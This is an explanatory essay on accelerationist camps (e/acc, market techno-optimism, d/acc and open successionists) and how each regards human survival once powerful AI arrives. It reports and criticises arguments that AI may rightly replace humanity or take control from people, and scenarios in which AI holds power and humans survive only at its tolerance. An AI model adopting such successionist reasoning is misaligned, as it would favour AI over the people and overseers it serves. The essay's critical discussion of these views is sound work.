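# How accelerationist camps differ on whether human survival matters

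## The camps and what "human survival" can mean

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and economic change, today above all the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Accelerationists disagree about what the speed is for, and even about whether humans need to survive. In 2022 the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement, wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". In their view, thinking could move from living bodies into machines without the loss of anything important. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, also wants faster technology, but since 2023 he has made human survival and human agency the aim. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) continues this theme with a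 discussion of "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom.

Four accelerationist camps have taken positions on whether human survival matters. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist posting as "Beff Jezos", launched one of them, e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022 with the pseudonymous "bayeslord" and a few others. They care most about the growth of intelligence, and defend that priority with an argument from thermodynamics.

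Market techno-optimists expect free markets and technology, including AI, to make people better off. Their best-known text is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in 2023.

Buterin's programme, d/acc, dates from the same year. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. He would speed up technologies of these kinds first, so that humans survive the arrival of powerful AI and stay in charge afterwards.

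In this debate, a posthumanist holds that what matters can pass to beings that are not human. The open posthumanists say outright that AI may rightly inherit the future. They include Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, and Daniel Faggella, whose term "worthy successor" means an AI so valuable that it would be right for it to take over from humanity.

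The labels are a poor guide to what people believe. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Andreessen among the technology figures drawn to e/acc, some of whom added the letters to their display names. An "e/acc" in a profile shows little more than a dislike of slowing down. When Verdon and Buterin debated in 2026, the hosts of a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* presented the dispute as one about pace, concentration of power and loss of control. Two people could agree on all three and still disagree about whether it matters that the beings in control are human.

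### Where accelerationism came from

E/acc took its name and some of its vocabulary from a tradition that centres on the English philosopher Nick Land. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land's short 2017 history of the idea, goes back to *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push further into it, and recommended that they "accelerate the process". Land also quotes Karl Marx, who in 1848 favoured free trade because it would bring on the revolution sooner. Marx, at least, saw speeding up capitalism as a way to end it, but Land favoured speeding it up without the aim of revolution.

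Land explains capitalism using a distinction from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. A thermostat uses negative feedback to bring a room back to a set temperature when it drifts. In positive feedback, each change leads to more change in the same direction. Land thinks capitalism is a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry keep stimulating each other and no outside party sets the target. He writes, "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master."

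Land had drawn the conclusion long before, in "Meltdown", a 1994 talk at the University of Warwick reprinted in his collection *Fanged Noumena*. He told his audience that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and under the cyberpunk prose his argument was economic. In his account, firms count human work as a wage cost, so they replace it with machines. Investors do not steer the process either, because they can profit only by going along with whatever maximises returns. Eventually markets "learn to manufacture intelligence", and from then on the system does not need people even to do its thinking, so humanity has become a "drag" on it.

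Land's theory has failed as a dated forecast. His list of thresholds starts 1500, 1756, 1884 and finishes 2008, 2010, 2011. Each gap is half the one before, so the series converges on 2012, a date humanity has outlived. The mechanism does not depend on the date, though, and interest in it has grown. The New Yorker's profile of Land, *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), describes a San Francisco party at which young employees of AI companies gathered round him to ask what would happen next. The theory seems to lack a reason to think that nothing could break the loop. Governments do sometimes counteract runaway change, as a thermostat counteracts changes in temperature. Land's answer in 2017 was that events now move too fast for institutions to make decisions in time. That may be true, but it does not show that slow institutions are powerless.

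The philosopher Vincent Lê argues in his Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026) that Land's target was always human narcissism, the belief that reality revolves around us. Around 1988, Land expected a revolt against capitalism to end this narcissism. By 1993, he thought capitalism's own technology would do so more effectively. If Lê is right, Land could move from the radical left to the "neo-reactionary" right, whose writers reject democracy, without much changing his view of human beings.

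The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys, a critic of accelerationism, coined the word. Lê dates it to a book Noys published in 2010, while the New Yorker dates it to 2008. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to claim it for an anti-capitalist politics, which Land thought hopeless because he regards capitalism and acceleration as the same thing. White supremacists also use the word, for terrorism meant to hasten social collapse. The man who murdered 51 people in Christchurch in 2019 used it in his manifesto. That usage is unrelated to the AI camps, but it appears in the same searches and security reports.

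In a footnote to their 2022 notes, e/acc's founders credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and they adopt the phrase "technocapital singularity" for the limit they think civilisation is heading towards. Their tone is much more optimistic than Land's. They write about consciousness spreading to the stars in machines, because they think it would not get there in biological form.

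Andreessen admires Land but reverses his view of what technology and markets do to people. He has called Land his favourite philosopher and, as Sobchak reports in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, lists him as a "patron saint". Andreessen's manifesto says the "techno-capital machine" works for us and may be "the most pro-human thing there is", whereas Land thinks it uses people up. Lê regards Andreessen's optimistic version as a misunderstanding of Land. It surely is, but Andreessen could still be right about markets.

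### Five things that could survive

Almost anyone in these camps can claim to favour survival, because the claim could be about at least five things:

- the people now alive;
- the biological species, *Homo sapiens*;
- human control over the future, meaning people's ability to set the direction of society and to change it later;
- human values or culture, from moral ideas to music;
- minds of any kind, whatever they run on.

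Human survival can mean the survival of the people now alive or of the species, and either is possible without the other. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, imagines an AI persuading everyone on Earth to freely choose not to have children. Everyone now alive gets a full life, but the species dies out over about 120 years. Torres distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process with whatever suffering and early death it involves, from "Being Extinct", the condition afterwards. In this scenario the process may harm nobody, in which case any objection has to be to the condition. A catastrophe that spared only a few thousand people would kill almost everyone but might preserve the species, since the estimates Torres gives for the smallest viable population range from 150 to 40,000.

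The species can also outlive its culture. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns describes a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. People still have human bodies and reproduce, but they no longer have science, art or complex language. Finneron-Burns also discusses a milder case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which humans are biologically unchanged but each generation starts from scratch, unaware that any earlier one existed.

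Of the items on the list, control is the one people could lose most comfortably. AI systems could run the economy, the courts and the armed forces so well that people lived long, pleasant lives and kept their languages, their festivals and everything else on the list, but could not take the decisions back if they tried. Buterin would consider this a defeat, even though someone who counts only welfare could call it a triumph.

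Finally, minds might go on without humans. Finneron-Burns considers "uploads", which are minds transferred from brains to computers that reproduce the brain's workings, and also conscious AI that is not based on any particular person's brain. Both depend on substrate independence, the claim that minds can run on materials other than living tissue. If the claim is true, discovery and enjoyment could continue without humans. If it is false, machines might still carry on parts of human culture, such as composing symphonies, with no mind left to hear or value them.

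Much of the sliding between these meanings comes from different definitions of "humanity". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Torres points out that, on this definition, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task) could kill every person on Earth without humanity going extinct. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill set a stricter test, counting descendants as human, even non-biological ones, if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. The killing would be no less a catastrophe under either definition, and Torres does not suggest otherwise. But two people can both say "we must avoid human extinction" while one of them is working to build what the other fears. Finneron-Burns would remove this ambiguity by requiring human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, so that machines that replaced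 us would have ended humanity even if they could do everything we do.

### Four outcomes

Arguments about AI and the human future mostly concern four outcomes, and different things on the list survive in each. In one, AI is a tool whose goals people set and can change, so everything on the list could survive. That depends on alignment (making an AI's goals and behavior match what its makers or humanity want) and on people keeping the power to overrule the AI.

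In a merger, humans join with AI, for example through brain implants or uploading, until no clear line separates the two. Many transhumanists, who think people should use technology to change and extend themselves, hope for something like this. The e/acc founders think that treating transhumanism as the only moral path shows too much attachment to the human form. Whether people would still be the same people after a merger is a separate problem.

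Being kept means that AI holds the power and humans survive because it tolerates or looks after them. This could happen through a handover, in which people deliberately give AI lasting control over the direction of society, or because an AI takes control without their consent.

Succession means that AI takes humanity's place. Successionism is the view that it should, even if humans die out. An AI could replace humanity without being a worthy successor, and a successionist who cares about the successor's quality would be as appalled by that as anyone else.

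### Jokes, predictions and endorsements

It is hard to tell what some accelerationists want because so much of what they say in public is banter. Verdon has admitted that his announcement of e/acc was a bit of a "shitpost". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once posted "You cannot out-accelerate me", which is almost no evidence of what he thinks should happen to humans. A written manifesto is better evidence, especially if its author has had time to retract it and has not.

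In their 2022 notes, which they called "quickly put together", the e/acc founders wrote that the movement as a whole has no allegiance to the biological substrate, but that only "parts of e/acc", Verdon among them, consider themselves post-humanists. They gave reasons for the line about the biological substrate, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a joke. Still, the notes don't show that a typical follower wants humans gone. The New Atlantis reports that Bayeslord later complained about people who thought e/acc opposed work on alignment, and called such "reliability engineering" valuable.

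Predicting that AI will replace humans is different from approving of it. Torres cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has put the chance that AI annihilates humanity above 95% and wants AI development shut down for that reason. Altman was half joking when he predicted in 2015 that AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world", with some great companies in the meantime. People can also approve of replacement without predicting it. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, argued in 2017 that if artificial beings would have much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction and leave them the resources, which he could argue without believing that anyone would do it.

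A position between the two is that replacement is inevitable, so people might as well help. This argument needs another premise, because many unavoidable things are bad and people generally try to delay them. The e/acc founders offer something like this premise when they speak of following the "will of the universe".

Land is harder to place. At the San Francisco party, the musician Grimes told him that she felt an urge to make it all stop "and see beauty more". Land replied that AI "will persuade you that technology eating the universe is more beautiful". This was a prediction, and he did not say that AI would be right, but he had also been talking about "holy, holy, holy capitalism" and did not sound neutral. He predicts the end of the human era and evidently relishes it, but his own theory makes it difficult for him to argue that it would be good, because he describes the process as nihilistic,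 with no purpose except its own growth.

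## The e/acc founders: the growth of intelligence comes first

Verdon thinks that the more intelligence the universe contains, the better. In July 2026, on the physicist Stephen Hsu's podcast Manifold, he called more intelligence for civilisation "the ultimate good". The argument for this dates from July 2022, when he and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Its few dozen short points go from the physics of heat to the regulation of AI, and the first three contain most of the physics.

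### Heat and replication

The founders start from "dissipative adaptation", a theory Jeremy England developed as a physicist at MIT. It concerns matter that continually receives energy from an outside source, as the Earth's surface does from the Sun. A clump of molecules that absorbs a burst of energy can cross a barrier into a new arrangement. If it then releases the energy as heat, it no longer has enough to cross back. After many such steps, the molecules may end up in arrangements that are unusually good at absorbing energy from that particular source and releasing it. England suggested that a process like this helped life to begin.

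The mathematics rests on an equation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999, following a related one by Christopher Jarzynski. Take a microscopic process that gives off an amount of heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, and compare it with the same process run backwards:

probability forwards / probability backwards = e^(Q/kT)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Ten units of kT is a tiny amount of heat, but a process that releases that much is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. Eggs break and do not reassemble for the same reason. In 2013 England used this to derive a limit on copying. If something copies itself at rate g, and a copy falls back into its ingredients at rate d, then g/d is at most e^(Q/kT + S), where Q is the heat released per copy and S is the change in entropy (roughly, disorder) inside the system, in units of k. So anything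 that copies itself quickly and durably has to produce entropy.

The founders draw a much stronger conclusion from this. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. Crooks's equation does contain an exponential, but it compares a process with its own reversal, while the founders use it to compare different futures. That comparison also depends on how stable each arrangement is and how easily matter can get into it. England's limit doesn't support their claim either. It only sets a minimum on the heat a fast replicator must give off, and giving off heat does not make anything replicate, which is why the Sun could heat the Moon for over four billion years without producing life there.

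Verdon explained the idea more informally to Lex Fridman, shortly after Forbes identified him as Beff Jezos. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he points out that people produce far more heat than a rock of the same mass, and he calls life "a sort of fire". A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts, or a watt or two per kilogram. But a kilogram of firewood that burns up in an hour gives off more than 4,000 watts, so if heat production were the measure of value, a forest fire would rank above a living forest.

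By 2026 Verdon's answer to this was to count persistence as well. He told Hsu that he wanted to maximise the "coherence time" of civilisation, meaning how long it can keep itself going. That rules out the fire, which soon goes out. It also adds a goal that can conflict with the first, since a civilisation that uses up its free energy as fast as it can will run out sooner. Thermodynamics does not determine how much speed to give up for more time.

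### From organisms to markets

The founders present evolution and intelligence as special cases of the same principle. Things that copy themselves well become more common, whether or not Jeremy England's theory is right. In their account, intelligence then does within a lifetime what evolution does over generations, by letting an organism spot patterns that help it get resources. That seems a reasonable explanation of why some animals have brains, but it does not show that nature favours intelligence in general. Brains use a lot of energy, and bacteria have survived without them for more than three billion years.

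The founders then turn to states and companies, which they call "meta-organisms", made of many people as a body is made of cells. These compete for resources, and the founders argue that in a capitalist economy the resources tend to go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. They conclude that capitalism finds energy and puts it to use much as an intelligent being would, an idea they took from Land. Verdon still holds this view, and said on Manifold in 2026 that capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm.

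They also argue against central control. Planners work with simple models of a chaotic system, the information they get degrades on its way up, and anyone who corrupts the person at the top corrupts the whole system. Verdon gave Fridman the example of a company in which 10,000 people all report directly to the chief executive. Even an AI chief executive would struggle to take in everything they reported. This is the best part of the notes, though it doesn't rely on thermodynamics, and Friedrich Hayek made much the same argument about prices in 1945. A market may be the best way for people to get what they want, but this argument about means doesn't settle what they should want or whether there need to be people.

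The founders draw on the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher to support the value of variety. According to the simplest form of his 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection," a population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, counting only inherited differences and assuming the environment stays the same. Suppose half of a population grows by nothing a year and half by 10 percent. The average growth rate is 5 percent, and it starts to rise by a quarter of a percentage point a year as the fast growers become a larger share. If everyone grows at 5 percent, the average doesn't rise. If the two halves instead grow at minus 5 and plus 15 percent, the average is still 5 percent, but it starts to rise four times as fast, by one percentage point a year.

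In that last case half the population is also dying out. Selection works this way, and it is tolerable when the losers are failed products or bankrupt firms. The founders apply the theorem to "all variables" of companies and states, so they want governments to leave new technologies to the free market. But humanity has only one civilisation, so if an experiment goes badly enough, there is no better-adapted civilisation for selection to favour.

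In 2026, Hsu told Verdon that people who worry about AI would accept as much variance as they could get, as long as they could limit the risk of a very bad outcome for humans. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive inventions come from the unpredictable extremes. But engineers often make that trade, for example by running new jet engines to destruction on test stands, where a failure is informative and kills nobody. This may be harder to do with AI, but Fisher's theorem gives no reason to think it impossible.

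### Humans in the notes

The founders' reason for having no allegiance to the biological substrate is partly practical. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and they think only machine minds could reach it. They write that working on technology to move minds into machines is one of the best ways to speed the growth of civilisation. They don't call for anyone's death, but they also give no reason to object to a future without humans, provided it had more intelligence.

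The e/acc founders compare caring only about the human form to geocentrism, the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Verdon has kept using the comparison. He told Fridman that human intelligence is one point in a very large space of possible intelligences, and he told Hsu that people who find e/acc insufficiently human-centred are like those who yelled at Galileo. He is surely right about the space of possible intelligences. But Galileo's opponents were wrong about astronomy, and people can want humanity to survive without believing anything false about its place in the universe.

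The notes also argue that there would be no civilisation now if every species in our family tree had been afraid of branching off into something else. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks change is always bad. It is a weaker reason for a species to accept its own replacement, because earlier hominins gained nothing by giving way to humans, however glad humans may be that they did.

Philosophers use the word "zombies" for beings that behave as if they were conscious but experience nothing. A future populated only by zombies ought to worry the founders most. Verdon told Fridman that part of e/acc is to appreciate "the preciousness of consciousness in our universe", and a galaxy of machines with no experiences would contain no consciousness. According to the notes, there is no need to worry about zombies, because they would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage.

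A true zombie does everything its conscious twin does, so neither could outcompete the other. The founders may mean the weaker claim that machines without consciousness will turn out less capable. That could be true, but the notes offer no evidence for it, only an earlier point in which consciousness "is posited" as what intelligence turns into at sufficient scale. If the founders are wrong, the process they want to speed up might eliminate the consciousness they say they cherish, and no physical measure of growth would show the loss.

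### Does it follow that growth is good?

Even if every claim so far were true, the founders would still need to get from what the universe favours to what people should do. They do it by appealing to the "will of the universe". David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. A reader made the same point in a comment under the notes, with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil, and who then explains the nitrogen cycle. The doctor would be right that the nitrogen cycle exists, but that wouldn't justify letting her die.

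When Fridman suggested being wary of reducing human experience to an equation, Verdon compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people have to obey whether or not they believe in it. The comparison does little to support his case, because people obey gravity even when they climb stairs, and a laboratory that stops training an AI model likewise breaks no law of thermodynamics. If the laws of physics guaranteed acceleration, it would not need a movement to promote it, and if people can choose to slow down, they need a reason not to. Verdon's own statements seem inconsistent on this point. He told Hsu that people do not have the power to stop progress, but said later in the same recording that without a campaign like e/acc's "we would have pretty bad outcomes".

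His slogan "accelerate or die" is a better argument, because it does not try to derive values from physics. He starts from the wish to continue, which most people already have, and claims that groups that stop adapting lose out to those that keep adapting. The example he gave Hsu was an asteroid, which a civilisation could deflect if it had kept accelerating but not if it had frozen its technology. This may well be sound advice, but it depends on what one wants to continue. Someone who wants humans to continue has a reason to build asteroid defences, but no obvious reason to build something that would replace them.

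Verdon comes close to conceding this. He told Hsu that every system that persists faces a trade-off, because it dies out if it never changes as the world moves on, but loses its connection with what it was if it changes quickly. He described this connection as "mutual information", a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. So if humanity accelerated enough, it might be "successful" only in the sense that its successors were. Deciding how much resemblance to give up for how much fitness requires a value judgment, which Verdon's physics doesn't provide.

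Verdon would reply that his values are at least objective. He describes effective altruists, the charitable movement that e/acc's name parodies, as mostly wanting to increase happiness and reduce suffering. He thinks pleasure and pain are only rough indicators of whether the body will survive. In his view, maximising pleasure leads to drugs, slot machines and endless scrolling, so he would rather maximise survival and growth directly. He is probably right about why pain evolved, but knowing why it evolved doesn't make it less unpleasant.

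Verdon measures civilisations on the Kardashev scale, which ranks them by how much power they use. In Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation that uses P watts scores (log10 P − 6)/10. Humanity, at about 20 trillion watts, scores 0.73, and each further tenth of a point means ten times the power. Verdon told Fridman that there are not many ways to game a measure based on energy, but a civilisation could raise its score by wasting energy. He would presumably say that wasted energy doesn't count, since he speaks of energy that goes towards sustaining civilisation and helping it grow. Someone would then have to decide what counts as waste, so the measure would no longer be purely physical.

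Verdon's own company, Extropic, raises a similar difficulty. It is trying to build chips that get 10,000 times as much intelligence out of each watt. Such a chip could produce the same intelligence with far less power, which would be no progress on the Kardashev scale. So Verdon multiplies watts by intelligence per watt and calls the product the ultimate good, although there is no agreed unit for intelligence.

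He does not really keep to the Kardashev scale himself. He told Hsu that, from the standpoint of physics, suffering is "not even an objective thing". Yet he also said that people should avoid causing unnecessary suffering on the way to the future, and he recommended engineering humans for life on Mars partly because the alternative was to let millions be born there and see who survived. These are decent views, but he could not have derived them from that scale.

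### One replicator that consumes nearly everything

In July 2026 "roon", a pseudonymous poster who works at OpenAI, put a harder case to Verdon, in which one successful replicator could consume nearly everything. A machine that only copied itself, turning forests, cities and rival machines into more copies, would capture free energy very quickly, so by the standard of the 2022 notes the universe favours it. It would also end the variety that the founders prize, because selection removes the differences it acts on and can leave a single winner. The founders usually write as if growth and variety go together, but in this case they would have to choose between them.

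Verdon's main defence against worries of this kind is the market. He told Fridman that people run the AIs that are useful to them and stop running the others, which puts AI under the same sort of pressure that turned wolves into dogs. In his view, companies and consumers act in their own interest, so they will not fund things that harm them. If so, those taking part in a market would have no reason to destroy conscious beings who were valuable to them.

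But a market values things for what buyers can get out of them. Chickens are very probably conscious and certainly valuable, yet farms supplying the market keep billions of them in conditions that nobody would choose for a dog. Verdon calls concern about shrimp farms a distraction. People are currently safer than chickens because they are the buyers. That protection would weaken if AI systems did most of the work and controlled most of the capital, because the buyers shaping new AIs would increasingly be other AIs.

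Fridman raised nearly this point when he cited Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who thinks natural selection favours AIs over humans and could end in human extinction. Verdon answered that humans and AI are very powerful together, and that it was "not clear" to him that pure AI would win. It is also not clear that pure AI would lose. In chess, a strong human could once improve a computer's play but now mostly hinders it.

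He has other replies, some of them stronger. He doubts that any single system could dominate, because one central mind can take in only so much information and has a single point of failure. He also expects AI to improve steadily rather than overnight, because learning to control matter takes many costly experiments. He wants to spread open-source models so that rival AIs stay roughly equal in strength and can hold each other in check. He told Hsu that a large gap in AI capabilities was the greatest danger.

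These are reasonable replies to someone who fears a coup by one laboratory's AI, but they offer less to someone who fears a balance of power among AIs in which people have no share. They also amount to a plan for stopping something that, on the founders' own account, the universe would favour. Verdon evidently thinks some kinds of growth are worth preventing. He told Hsu that a world government with a single all-powerful AI would be a kind of "1984", and that he would "rather die" than let it happen. He added that it would stifle progress, but his willingness to die to prevent it suggests that he also cares about freedom for its own sake.

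### How Verdon has described the human future since 2022

*twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* is a transcript of a public audio session the founders held with Andreessen in March 2023. Verdon recalled having had "some sort of cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent" when he worked in physics, which blurs a distinction that he and bayeslord had carefully drawn eight months earlier. Andreessen then gave his own version of accelerationism. He said that progress had stagnated for fifty years, which meant "all the gains in human welfare not happening". Verdon replied "Nailed it" when Andreessen asked if that was e/acc.

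It was a surprising answer from someone who had founded his movement on the belief that human-centred ethics was out of date. The less comfortable side of the idea came up later in the session, when Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, explained Land's view of capitalism and said that the techno-capital machine might not work for the benefit of humanity. Andreessen added that people would then be its slaves. When Masad returned to e/acc, he described capitalism as something that "keeps giving", and Andreessen agreed that it was good, but nobody said what would follow if Land were right.

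Bayeslord's worries in that session were mostly political. He traced his involvement in e/acc to a 2019 paper in which Nick Bostrom discussed worldwide surveillance and a world government as protection against catastrophic technologies. Bayeslord did not want "to live in a panopticon". He thought nobody could write rules for something as complicated as civilisation and expect them to hold for thousands of years. He wanted AI capabilities spread widely so that everyone's defences could improve together. He also disavowed violence on behalf of e/acc. None of these positions depends on a view about whether something else should succeed humans.

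Verdon was friendlier to people in the interview with Fridman than the notes had been. When asked whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans, he said the most likely future was one in which humans augment themselves with AI, alongside other AI with no connection to biology. He spoke of a responsibility to the larger number of future humans that a bigger civilisation could support, and said that e/acc and effective altruism both want humanity to flourish. But he also said "we may dilute ourselves", and that things would converge on whatever arrangement of matter or information led to the most growth. Humans do well in this future because he expects them to be part of that arrangement, and he did not say what he would want if they weren't.

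Verdon kept using both registers in public. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, a transcript of another audio session from after his unmasking, he measures progress by the "scope and scale of civilization", a phrase vague enough for almost anyone to accept. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) opens with a line from his X account about building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, Adams and Hoffman's (2024) interview with him for the Bankless podcast, includes a segment titled "Cancer Also Grows?", the same objection raised earlier in the comments.

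Some of the difference in tone between Verdon's tweets and his interviews is deliberate. He told Hsu's co-interviewer in 2026 that he had invented Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" and had argued the opposite of the prevailing position to pull opinion towards the middle. That is a good reason to discount the tweets, but it gives little reason to discount what he said at length under his own name in the same interview.

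There he gave biology more credit than before. He called it "totally underexplored", pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and hoped that AI would help people to become cleverer and live longer. He also laid out the options for humans as he sees them:

- stay biological and unchanged, and "progressively become low fitness and die out";
- stay biological but change fast, perhaps with machines guiding the genetics;
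- merge with the machines, through wearables or implants.

There would also be purely synthetic beings with no link to humans. He expects all the paths to be tried, and said he was "at peace" with that. He would upload himself if he could, but he doesn't need to live forever.

Hsu twice asked Verdon about people who want what Hsu called their "ape body" to remain at the centre of things, and who would not be consoled by something better if humans disappeared. Verdon first said that evolution had given people this attachment, and that one had to step back from it and look at the whole. He wanted a morality that did not depend on what a mind is made of, and said people should think about adapting human culture to the persistence of machines, as well as the reverse. He then apologised and asked what the question had been, and when Hsu raised the point again, he answered "accelerate or die".

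His wording has softened, and he now forecasts a better future for people who are willing to change. His values have not changed much. If they had, he would probably have said that a future with humans would be better than one with more intelligence and no humans, but Hsu gave him two good openings to say so and he took neither. His view of regulation has changed more. He told his interviewers that he used to favour pure decentralisation. He now thinks that a balance is important and that "maybe we can have some regulation for AI", of a broad kind, like a central bank setting a single interest rate. For now, he still thinks no regulation is best.

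### What other people in e/acc want

Verdon told Fridman that e/acc is a "very thin cultural framework" and that people are free to make their own versions of it. Supporters need only believe that the process that produced life and civilisation is good and should continue. This is easy to agree with, and people have done so for very different reasons.

Many expect people's lives to get better. In the session with Andreessen, a speaker called Anton argued that most humans who have ever lived were miserable, starving or dying in childbirth, and that technology ended much of that suffering. He thought technologists had to improve people's lives materially if they wanted people to believe in progress. Masad hoped that AI would make everyone smarter. Fridman read out a list of four e/acc goals, one of which was to increase human flourishing through policies that favour economic growth and a larger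 population. Wanting a larger population would make little sense for someone who expected humans to die out.

For others, e/acc is mainly about morale. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing an interview with Verdon on his blog, presents it as an antidote to dystopian science fiction. Lonsdale hopes for a cultural and then a technological renaissance in the West, a much more local ambition than filling the galaxy with minds. Verdon says he often hears from people who had been depressed about AI, discovered e/acc and started a company. Such people may support e/acc without having any opinion about thermodynamics. A person can favour open-source models and dislike regulation for reasons Hayek would have recognised, while assuming that the purpose of AI is to benefit human beings.

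A few sympathisers go further than the founders. Hsu, who co-founded a company that screens embryos for genetic traits, told Verdon he often says that something will have gone "very, very badly wrong" if, in the far future, an ape-like creature that can hold only ten objects in its working memory is still in charge.

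## Market techno-optimists: AI as a tool that serves people

Marc Andreessen expects humans to stay in charge and to multiply. He co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) calls the planet "dramatically underpopulated" and thinks the population could easily grow to 50 billion, and further once people settle other planets. He follows the economist Julian Simon, who called people "the ultimate resource" because more people have more ideas. Someone who thought machines could replace people without loss would not have this reason to want 50 billion people, since machines could supply the ideas.

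### People as the beneficiaries

Andreessen had made his case for AI four months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He starts from research showing that more intelligent people do better at almost everything, from school and work to health and settling conflicts. If AI can add to everyone's intelligence, he reasons, everyone should do better. In each of his examples, AI helps a person who keeps their role. He imagines a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, artist and caregiver, and even advisers for generals that would save lives by helping them make fewer mistakes.

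The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objects that countries at war often kill people on purpose, and that a good adviser would help them kill more. Andreessen accepts that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence.

Andreessen is much less patient with people who want to slow AI down. In the manifesto, he calls it "a form of murder" to prevent an AI that would have saved lives, and he mentions car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the deaths AI could stop. That definition is too broad, because it would also cover any decision by a16z to fund a video game company instead of a cancer laboratory. Still, the charge shows that he has the survival of ordinary living people in mind. He also assumes that AI itself will not kill many people. If there were a real chance that it would, delaying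 it could also save lives.

Andreessen wants people to do more than survive. He writes that a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". His list of enemies includes Friedrich Nietzsche's "Last Man", a contented creature who takes no risks, and he quotes Nietzsche's remark that this creature's species is as hard to get rid of as the flea. He would presumably be disgusted by a humanity that lived in comfort for a million years while machines looked after it.

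### Whether people would still have work

Andreessen wants people to be useful, so he needs them to have jobs however good AI becomes. He claims that in a properly free market, the economist David Ricardo's idea of comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology".

Suppose an AI system can produce either 100 designs or 20 translations in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five designs for each translation it makes, while the person gives up only one. The AI's owner therefore does better to keep the AI on designs and trade the person anything between one and five designs for each translation. Ricardo's reasoning holds however much better the AI is.

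Comparative advantage does not guarantee a decent wage, though. If the AI costs two dollars an hour to run and anyone can rent another copy, competition will push the price of a translation down to ten cents and the price of a design down to two cents. The person still has a comparative advantage in translation and earns five times as much from it as from designing, but makes only ten cents an hour.

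In his June essay, Andreessen considers what would happen if machines replaced all existing human labour. He expects prices to fall almost to zero, leaving people with money to spend on new things. Entrepreneurs would then hire both people and AI to make them, and if AI took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat. Ten cents might buy a great deal in such an economy, but not much land or electricity if the owners of AI systems were also bidding for them. Andreessen also doesn't explain why entrepreneurs would hire people when AI could do the new jobs for less. He cites 300 years of history in which machines raised wages, but those machines needed people to run them.

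Andreessen has better evidence that people gain from technology they do not own. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2 percent of the value they created in the second half of the twentieth century, and that the rest went mostly to consumers through lower prices. This is a good reason to expect even greedy AI companies to share their gains. But consumers need an income to benefit. If wages fell far enough, people would have to live on investments or on state payments, which Andreessen has described as farming people.

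### Land and Beff Jezos among the patron saints

Andreessen ends the manifesto with a list of more than fifty "patron saints" of techno-optimism. The first two are the e/acc founders, under their Twitter names, and Nick Land appears further down. 404 Media reported that Andreessen also had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle at the time. The list is strange for someone who wants a human population of 50 billion, since the e/acc founders have no allegiance to the human form and Land expects capitalism to discard it.

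Andreessen knew Land's theory when he wrote his manifesto, having discussed it with the e/acc founders seven months earlier in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. He told them he was not sure he was "a full effective accelerationist". Most accelerationists on the left and right, he said, wanted to speed things up in order to break them, while he wanted material progress. In the manifesto, he borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but described it as "the engine of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance".

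Andreessen's list is also not good evidence that he agrees with Land. He offers the names in place of endnotes, so they are closer to a reading list than a statement of his beliefs. They include Bertrand Russell, who was a socialist for most of his life, although the manifesto treats socialism as an enemy, and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel.

The most likely explanation is that Andreessen and the e/acc founders are in a coalition. Both oppose AI regulation, the precautionary principle (treating a new technology as dangerous until someone shows it is safe) and anyone who would slow growth. They can work together on this without agreeing on whether humans should still exist in a thousand years.

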